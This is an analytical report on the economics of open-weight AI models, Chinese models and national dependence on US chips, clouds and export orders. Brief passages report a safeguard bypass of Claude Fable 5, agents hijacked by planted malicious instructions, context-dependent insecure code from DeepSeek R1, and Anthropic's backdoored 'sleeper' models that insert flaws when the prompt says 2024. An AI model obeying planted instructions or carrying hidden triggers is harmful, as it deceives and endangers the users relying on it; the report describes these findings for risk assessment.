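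Mistral is almost certainly losing money. It planned to spend about €1 billion ($1.15 billion) on research and development in 2026, about $450 million more than its $700 million of revenue, and it also has to pay for inference, sales staff and engineers on customer projects. Cohere is probably losing money too if it trains models on a similar scale, since its estimated revenue is well below the $500 million to $1.2 billion a year needed to stay a few months behind the frontier.

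Investors are making up the difference. Mistral's valuation was €11.7 billion in September 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), and nearly doubled in a year. Mistral's latest valuation is about 60 times its annualised revenue from February, and Cohere's is about 105 times Sacra's estimate of its revenue. Both companies have presumably grown since, so the true multiples are lower, but investors are still paying mainly for expected future sales.

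Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* says the company's €3 billion round will pay for both research and data centres. The round could cover three years of research at the 2026 rate if Mistral spent nothing on data centres, but it plans to spend €1.2 billion on them in Sweden alone. The final training run for Large 4 cost only about $33 million, so Mistral can easily afford another run of that size and the research behind it.

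Funding for the model after next is less certain. If the cost of keeping up rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, €1 billion of research in 2026 becomes €3.5 billion in 2027, which is more than Mistral's whole funding round. Mistral could spend less and fall further behind, raise more money, or increase its revenue very quickly. Cohere is in a similar position. Its current funding round would bring in at most about US$5 billion, and it also has to pay for the computing infrastructure it promised Canada. Both companies can fund their next model, mostly with investors' money, but neither has shown that an open-weight developer's customers will pay for the one after that.

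### Why chip companies like free models

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people usually buy more of the other. AI models and chips are complements, so a company that sells chips can profit from a model that earns its developer nothing.

Suppose 60 cents of the $1 serving cost in the first example pays for chips. At $3 per million tokens, customers buy 10 trillion tokens a month and chip companies receive $6 million. If the price falls to $1.10 and customers buy 25 trillion, chip companies receive $15 million, although the developer loses nearly all its mark-up. Chip companies gain only because customers buy more tokens. If customers bought the same amount as before, chip companies would still receive $6 million.

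Nvidia has a further reason to support open models. A few large laboratories can bargain over chip prices or design their own chips, as Google does, but thousands of smaller hosts and businesses can't. They will tend to buy whatever chips the popular open models run on. The compressed version of Large 4 uses NVFP4, a number format designed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia also owns shares in Mistral.

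Other companies in the chip business have also invested in Mistral. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, led its 2025 funding round, and Samsung Electronics, a major maker of memory chips, led the 2026 round. As large manufacturers, both could also use Mistral's models, and they may simply expect the shares to rise. But investors in the chip business can be more patient than one that depends only on Mistral's profits.

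A company that sells access to closed models is in a weaker position, because customers can use an open model instead. Axios expects that if open models win, AI will become more like a commodity and profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic will come under pressure. It adds that restricting open models could hurt closed-model developers too, by raising the cost of AI and slowing its adoption.

Commercial interest doesn't fully predict what companies say in public. Google and OpenAI both signed the July letter supporting open weights, although most of their models are closed. Google also rents out computing power and can earn money by hosting other developers' models, so it had less to lose by signing than a company that only sells its own models.

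### Why buyers stay with closed models

In their 2025 paper *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology compared open and closed models using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models from different developers. Open models typically reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones and cost 87% less to use, but closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching whenever an open model was both better and cheaper than the closed one they were using.

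The $25 billion in missed savings is much easier to estimate than to explain. Customers may not know about the alternatives, may trust a familiar brand, or may find it expensive to rewrite and retest their software. Closed models may also be better in ways that tests don't measure. If so, the $25 billion is too high, because some customers were getting something for the extra money.

Usage on OpenRouter has since shifted heavily toward open models. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, and became the first open-model developer to receive the most requests. Eight of that month's top ten models by tokens handled were open-weight, seven of them from Chinese developers. This suggests that the customers Nagle and Yue studied were slow to switch rather than unwilling.

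OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, however. Its users are mostly software developers who compare models and can change between them easily, while a large company with a direct contract with OpenAI doesn't appear in the data at all. A share of tokens is also different from a share of revenue. If open models handled 70% of all tokens at a fifth of the closed price, they would receive less than a third of the money:

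(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 32%

A fair price comparison needs models of equal ability. In early September 2026, the best open model cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on Artificial Analysis's general index. It cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower. By late October, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index, and Google and Anthropic had released stronger models. The best open models then scored 32, compared with 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. No open model offers the abilities behind that 27-point gap, but customers who were satisfied with the best model of early 2026 have several cheap choices.

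Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers gives a better idea of what holds open models back. Half of them use both kinds of model, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones. But projects with open models reach production, meaning everyday use by real customers, 12 percentage points less often. The developers were asked about their difficulties with open models:

| Difficulty | Share naming it |
|---|---|
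| High computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| The model is not good enough | 17% |

Mozilla campaigns for open AI, which makes its finding about production more convincing. The answers also fit the services that Mistral sells. A closed developer includes hosting, updates and the usual security certificates in its price, while a business that downloads free weights has to arrange these itself or pay someone else to. Open developers can earn money by providing these services, but so can any cloud company with permission to host the model.

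### Do free Chinese models help or hurt?

Smaller developers benefit from free Chinese models when they use them in their own products and services. AI Singapore adapted Alibaba's Qwen for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, and Mistral earns fees by hosting Z.ai's GLM. Smaller developers can also copy Chinese laboratories' published methods. The effect is almost entirely positive for a public project that needs a good Tamil or Khmer model and has nothing to sell.

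For a company that sells its own model, the same releases are hard to compete with. Artificial Analysis measures both a model's score on its general index and the average cost of a task, and KIberblick gives the results from late October:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | $2.06 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | $5.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | $0.60 |

Large 4 costs less than half as much per task as GLM-5.3, partly because it generates fewer tokens. But DeepSeek's model scores higher than Large 4 and costs less than a third as much. A customer comparing only these two columns has no reason to choose Mistral. In coding, Large 4 narrowly leads the other open models on two tests, but that lead may not last. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, six days after the release of Large 4's weights, with a score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0,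 compared with 41% for Large 4.

This pressure has already changed Mistral's business. According to Sacra, Mistral stopped trying to compete mainly as an open-model laboratory after DeepSeek's V3 and R1 took the lead in price and ability in early 2025. Its revenue still grew twentyfold in about a year, and competition from free Chinese models may even have pushed it towards the customers who pay best. TIME (2026) describes Mistral's appeal to companies and governments that want to keep sensitive data on their own premises.

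Mistral could save most of its research budget by adapting Chinese models and selling only services. But any consultancy could do the same, so Mistral's profit margin on those services would probably fall. It would also lose the customers who choose Mistral because they don't want a Chinese model, even one hosted on European servers. Those customers are the main reason for Mistral to keep paying for its own pretraining, and how many of them there are matters more to its future than token prices.

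Prices for Chinese models could also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Other hosts can still undercut DeepSeek by serving the same weights, so it can't keep prices far above the cost of inference for long. That cost could rise for everyone if chips become scarcer, and smaller developers would gain no advantage from this unless they already owned chips.

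## Whether open weights reduce dependence or move it

Governments pay for national or shared models mainly because they want to depend less on foreign suppliers. But besides weights, an AI service needs chips, a data centre, electricity, people who can run it and, before long, a better model. A country can have a secure supply of some of these and still depend on foreign suppliers for others.

| Layer | What holding the weights changes | What stays the same |
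|---|---|---|
| Access to a running model | Nobody else can switch off a copy on the user's own computers | A hosted copy still depends on the host |
| The weights | The user can keep, study and retrain them | The licence may limit some uses |
| Newer versions | The user can improve the old version | The developer decides what to release, and when |
| Chips | The user can choose any chip that runs the model | Most suitable chips come from Nvidia, under US export rules |
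| Cloud and energy | The user can move the model to another host | Someone has to supply servers and power |
| Skilled staff | Local engineers can run and adapt the model | Few of them learn to pretrain one |

### The June suspension

The clearest test of the first layer came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that find and fix software flaws. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After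 Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

Since Anthropic couldn't check nationalities as people logged in, Americans lost both models too. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June and access returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos after the government approved them on 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones, when the order ended.

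The order alarmed politicians more than it disrupted work. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. They had only had it for three days, so few can have built anything important on it. Losing a model that a hospital had relied on for a year would do far more harm. The order still matters as a precedent. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), called it the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

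People who held open weights kept full access to their models. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, and the American control on weights never covered published ones. *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* reports that the order relied on an export category from January 2025, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) describes as a control on certain advanced closed-weight models. Open models also had some of the abilities that worried the government. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Fable, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary.

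However, the best fallback in June was probably another closed American model. Claude Opus 4.8 was still available and somewhat better than the leading open models. Open weights would have been much more valuable if the order had covered every American model. Such an order is now more plausible than it was. Also in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A customer who had signed up with both companies as a precaution would have had trouble with both.

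A future order might also apply only to foreigners. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to determine users' nationality. If companies develop these, Washington could cut off foreign users without inconveniencing American ones, and would face less pressure at home to restore access.

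### How few suppliers there are

Most companies that buy closed models buy them from very few suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled about 88% of the requests that American businesses' own software sent to AI models. The estimate doesn't cover European or Asian businesses, which may use more local or Chinese models.

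The other layers are concentrated too. Nolan reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from non-EU countries, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing. A French ministry could therefore download a French model but still run it on an American company's servers.

That would protect it from an order about models but not from sanctions on the customer. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in 2025, and he can no longer use American digital services. The Council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary cloud services is unlikely, but warns that building data centres in France won't stop Washington from switching off an American service that runs in them.

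### What Mistral controls when it hosts GLM-5.2

Many European organisations use a Chinese open model through a local host, so a single service can combine European hosting with a Chinese model. For example, the French company Mistral began offering GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in August 2026.

Mistral owns or rents the servers, sets the price and decides who can use the service. Customers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States, though Mistral says subcontractors may handle limited amounts of data outside the chosen region. Customers can also pay for a guaranteed level of service. Z.ai doesn't see the requests, because the model runs on Mistral's computers.

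Z.ai controlled GLM 5.2's training data, taught the model what to refuse and chose when to publish it, and Z.ai will decide the same things for the next version. Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) states that Mistral serves the model without modifications, so customers get the original's faults as well as its abilities.

Mistral also decides how long to offer the model. It deprecated GLM-5.2 on 29 September, seven weeks after announcing it, and told customers to use GLM-5.3 for new work. A bank that had spent those weeks testing GLM-5.2 for a regulated task would have to test the newer model before moving to it, whereas a bank with its own copy could keep using GLM-5.2 indefinitely. A customer who uses an open model through a host is still renting it, but can take the same model to another host, which nobody can do with Fable.

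Mistral also relies on an American cloud company for some of the capacity behind its growth. According to Mistral (2026), it has expanded a partnership with Microsoft to get more computing in Europe. Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, which makes them less exposed to trouble at Mistral, though those with accounts at an American cloud company remain exposed to trouble there.

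### Bias and security in Chinese models

Running a Chinese model on servers in Paris keeps the data there but doesn't change how the model was trained. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. The models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their task. The US government wants people to buy American AI, so similar results from a European or Asian institute would be more convincing.

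Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The American security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of its responses to ordinary requests. When testers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of the model's training rather than deliberate sabotage. A company that tested R1 only on neutral requests would have missed this increase.

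Further training can remove much of the censorship. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 avoided or answered with official Chinese positions. It trained the model further on 40,000 prompts about these subjects in several languages, and reported that the new version answered openly and reasoned as well as before. Outside researchers led by Can Rager later found that a smaller model from the same project did answer openly, but that some refusals returned when they compressed it. Hosts often compress models to run them on fewer chips, so they need to test the exact version they serve.

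Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Neither the American government's tests nor CrowdStrike's found a planted trigger of this kind in a Chinese model. But testing a model's answers can't rule out a trigger the buyer doesn't know, and open weights alone don't reveal it. Investigators can at least search the training data of a fully open model such as Apertus.

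These tests covered older DeepSeek models, so GLM-5.2 may behave better or worse. The risk depends mostly on how the model is used. Its answers about Taiwan matter little to someone who uses it to sort invoices, but they matter a great deal to a broadcaster or a foreign ministry. A power company should worry more about flawed code.

Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese media, quotes a report in which European think tanks predict that distrust of Chinese technology will last. Lingua Sinica also notes that GLM-5.2 had become the fourth most used model on OpenRouter, so plenty of buyers have decided that a cheap, capable model is worth the risk.

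### When the next Chinese model is late

A country that adapts Chinese models needs Chinese developers to keep publishing good ones. Some already hold back their best work. Alibaba published many of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but sold the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Moonshot offers Kimi K3 with open weights, though large hosts have to pay for it. The leading Chinese laboratories still publish models, but countries that adapt them would fall further behind if the laboratories published only the smaller ones and sold access to the largest.

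Delays are a more immediate problem. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation. New US computing rules could push the release into 2027.

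Those rules took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries because they could not import them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as closing this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Anyone supplying advanced American-controlled chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. One H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units:

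12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about a twelfth of the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4. A Chinese company could still rent enough for experiments but not for a large training run. The rule counts linked data centres together, so spreading a run over several sites might not avoid it. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule concerns computing for Chinese companies. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, it doesn't stop a French company from running a Chinese model for French customers. It will affect those customers later, because it will keep Chinese laboratories from training some models.

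Moonshot usually brings out a major model every six months. People familiar with its plans told The Business Times that the gap could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the best closed model on the day it appears, and its users then wait for the next one:

| Time between releases | Average distance behind | Distance just before the next release |
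|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |

Users can switch to another open model in the meantime. AI Singapore has changed its base model several times and could do so again. But the new rule affects all Chinese laboratories, which make most of the best open models, so the alternatives could be delayed too.

Chinese open models offer less independence from the United States than they seem to. In July, a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official was right, K3's successor depends partly on American chips and models, and Washington is restricting both.

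Z.ai has gone further in replacing American chips. The US government has barred it from buying advanced Nvidia chips since January 2025, and it trained GLM-5.2 without them, according to Tom's Hardware. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that Z.ai still needs foreign computing, even with smaller models.

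Washington could also target the models' users. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes how Americans debated whether to ban Chinese open models after Kimi K3 appeared. A ban would not delete copies in Europe or Asia, but it could make American cloud companies stop hosting the models, and companies with American customers might stop using them to avoid trouble.

### Chips, power and Nvidia

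The November rule directly affects some middle powers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption. A Singaporean laboratory buying its own new chips may therefore have to wait for a licence when an American cloud company in Singapore does not. AI Singapore needs few chips for its adaptation work and could rent them, but a national pretraining programme would be much more exposed to the rule.

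Chips that a country already has will keep working during an embargo. If they last five years, the embargo would at first stop the country from adding capacity and only later reduce what it could run. Open weights help a little, because engineers can move a model to another maker's chips, though they may need months to get it running well.

The new rule may make chips cheaper for everyone outside China. The Business Times reported that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 about four weeks later, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The lower price is still well above the $4 assumed earlier. At $7.19, the eight chips that Large 4 needs would cost about $42,000 a month instead of $23,000, so even fewer businesses would save money by running the model themselves.

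Power is a smaller expense for a single user. A server with eight such chips draws roughly 15 kilowatts, which costs about €2,200 a month at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour. For a country that wants gigawatts, the difficulty is getting connected to the grid. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would limit permitting to 12 months for some data centres, but *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* points out that it gives them no right to a grid connection. A data centre could get its permit within a year and then wait several more years for electricity.

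Nvidia appears in several of these layers. It sells most of the chips, owns shares in Mistral, is investing in Cohere and hosts the coalition that is building a shared open model. It also offers GLM-5.2 on its own service and makes the Nemotron models that AI Singapore now uses. A government that used Mistral's models and kept Nemotron in reserve would still depend on Nvidia, because both rely on its chips and, to different degrees, on its money.

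Nvidia can't take back weights that people have downloaded, and it earns more if many organisations run their own models. It is therefore a friendlier supplier than a company that competes with those organisations. But it must follow American export law, so a government that relies on Nvidia also depends on the US government.

### Renting, owning and ageing

Supporters of open weights often compare using closed models to renting a home and using open ones to owning it. Hrant Kostanyan makes this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). He says open weights let organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers, check safety claims themselves and compete without fear that a supplier will change the terms. He adds that relying on a few closed laboratories is risky because one outage, price rise or government order can affect every business built on them.

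Kostanyan leads AI governance work at Reflection, an American company that builds open models and whose investors include Nvidia. Reflection gains if governments accept his argument, but what happened in June is a good example of his point. Unlike the user of a closed service, someone who has downloaded a model can refuse a change to it.

"Ownership" overstates what users of open-weight models get. Most people who download a model get only a licence to use it, sometimes with restrictions such as Mistral's limits on hosting Large 4. Users who can't afford the chips to run a model have to rent a running copy. Models also lose much of their value within a year or two, as better ones appear.

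That last point is the basis of the best reply to Kostanyan. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, an essay written just after the June order, argues that a delay of a few months can be decisive against an adversary. A defender has to protect a whole computer system from an attacker who needs only one hole, and the attacker may find it first if the defender's model is half a year older than the attacker's. The essay makes the same case for military work, intelligence and financial trading. Its author was impressed by GLM-5.2 but still preferred American models for difficult coding.

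The gap also grows if new releases stop. If open releases ended today, open models would be about 16 months behind after a year. On Mozilla's trend, every 4.4 months of progress makes the tasks a model can manage 1.74 times as long:

1.74^(16.4 ÷ 4.4) ≈ 8

The best closed model would then handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open one could. After an 18-day interruption, the difference would hardly have changed. Open weights therefore protect well against a short cut-off but poorly against a long one, at least for work that needs the strongest model. For work that doesn't, such as translating letters, the old model would perform as well as before.

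The essay proposes that Europe make itself harder to cut off instead of trying to match the frontier. Europe would build large data centres and host American companies' computing in them, so that any order against Europe would also hurt American customers. This is reasonable as one protection among several, but the June order disrupted American customers too, and the government still took 18 days to lift it. That disruption may have shortened the suspension, but it did not prevent the order.

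A shared or national model addresses a different part of the problem, the supply of newer versions. If European and Asian partners trained a new model every year, they would no longer have to wait for Z.ai, Moonshot or Nvidia to publish one, though they would still train on imported chips. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the shutdown by calling for the EU to pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Nolan.

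They would also need skilled people, and open weights help least with that. Engineers can learn to run and adapt a downloaded model, but learning to pretrain one takes a large cluster and several attempts. The French AI and Digital Council says France offers few jobs at the frontier outside Mistral and AMI Labs. The council sees American restrictions on foreign staff as a chance to recruit, provided the recruits have something ambitious to work on.

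### Evidence that dependence has fallen

Governments often count national models, downloads or local data centres. None of these shows whether a service would survive a dispute. It is more useful to take a service and ask what would happen to it in particular cases:

| How an agency gets its AI | The US bars foreigners from American models | American clouds cut the agency off | Its country can't import chips | Z.ai stops releasing models |
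|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 from Anthropic | Stops | Probably stops | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| GLM-5.2 on an American cloud | Continues | Stops until it moves | Mostly unaffected | Continues but ages |
| GLM-5.2 on Mistral's servers | Continues | Mostly continues | Continues, with little room to grow | Continues but ages |
| GLM-5.2 on its own servers | Continues | Continues | Continues until the chips fail | Continues but ages |

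The agency's own servers do best in the first two cases. In the last two, a foreign closed service does better because someone else buys the chips and trains the next model. An agency that moves from the first row to the fourth trades a risk of sudden loss for a risk of slow decline. Many governments would sensibly accept that trade for a hospital's records system, but it is harder to justify for cyberdefence.

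A practice cut-off would give the best evidence of dependence. A hospital or tax office could block one supplier for a week, without warning its staff, and measure how much work stopped and how long the replacement took to set up. It should then repeat the exercise with every supplier under the same government blocked at once, because using three American companies offers little protection if the US government orders them all to stop service. If the disruption shrank from year to year while the institution used AI for more of its work, its dependence would have fallen.

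One good release is weak evidence that developers outside the United States and China can keep supplying new models. Stronger evidence would be one such developer publishing several generations in a row, with reliable funding and without falling further behind. Large 4 is a first step towards that. For chips, convincing evidence of reduced dependence would be an important model running at full scale on hardware from two makers that don't need the same government's permission to sell. GLM-5.2 is a strong model trained without Nvidia chips, but it depended on Chinese chips instead.
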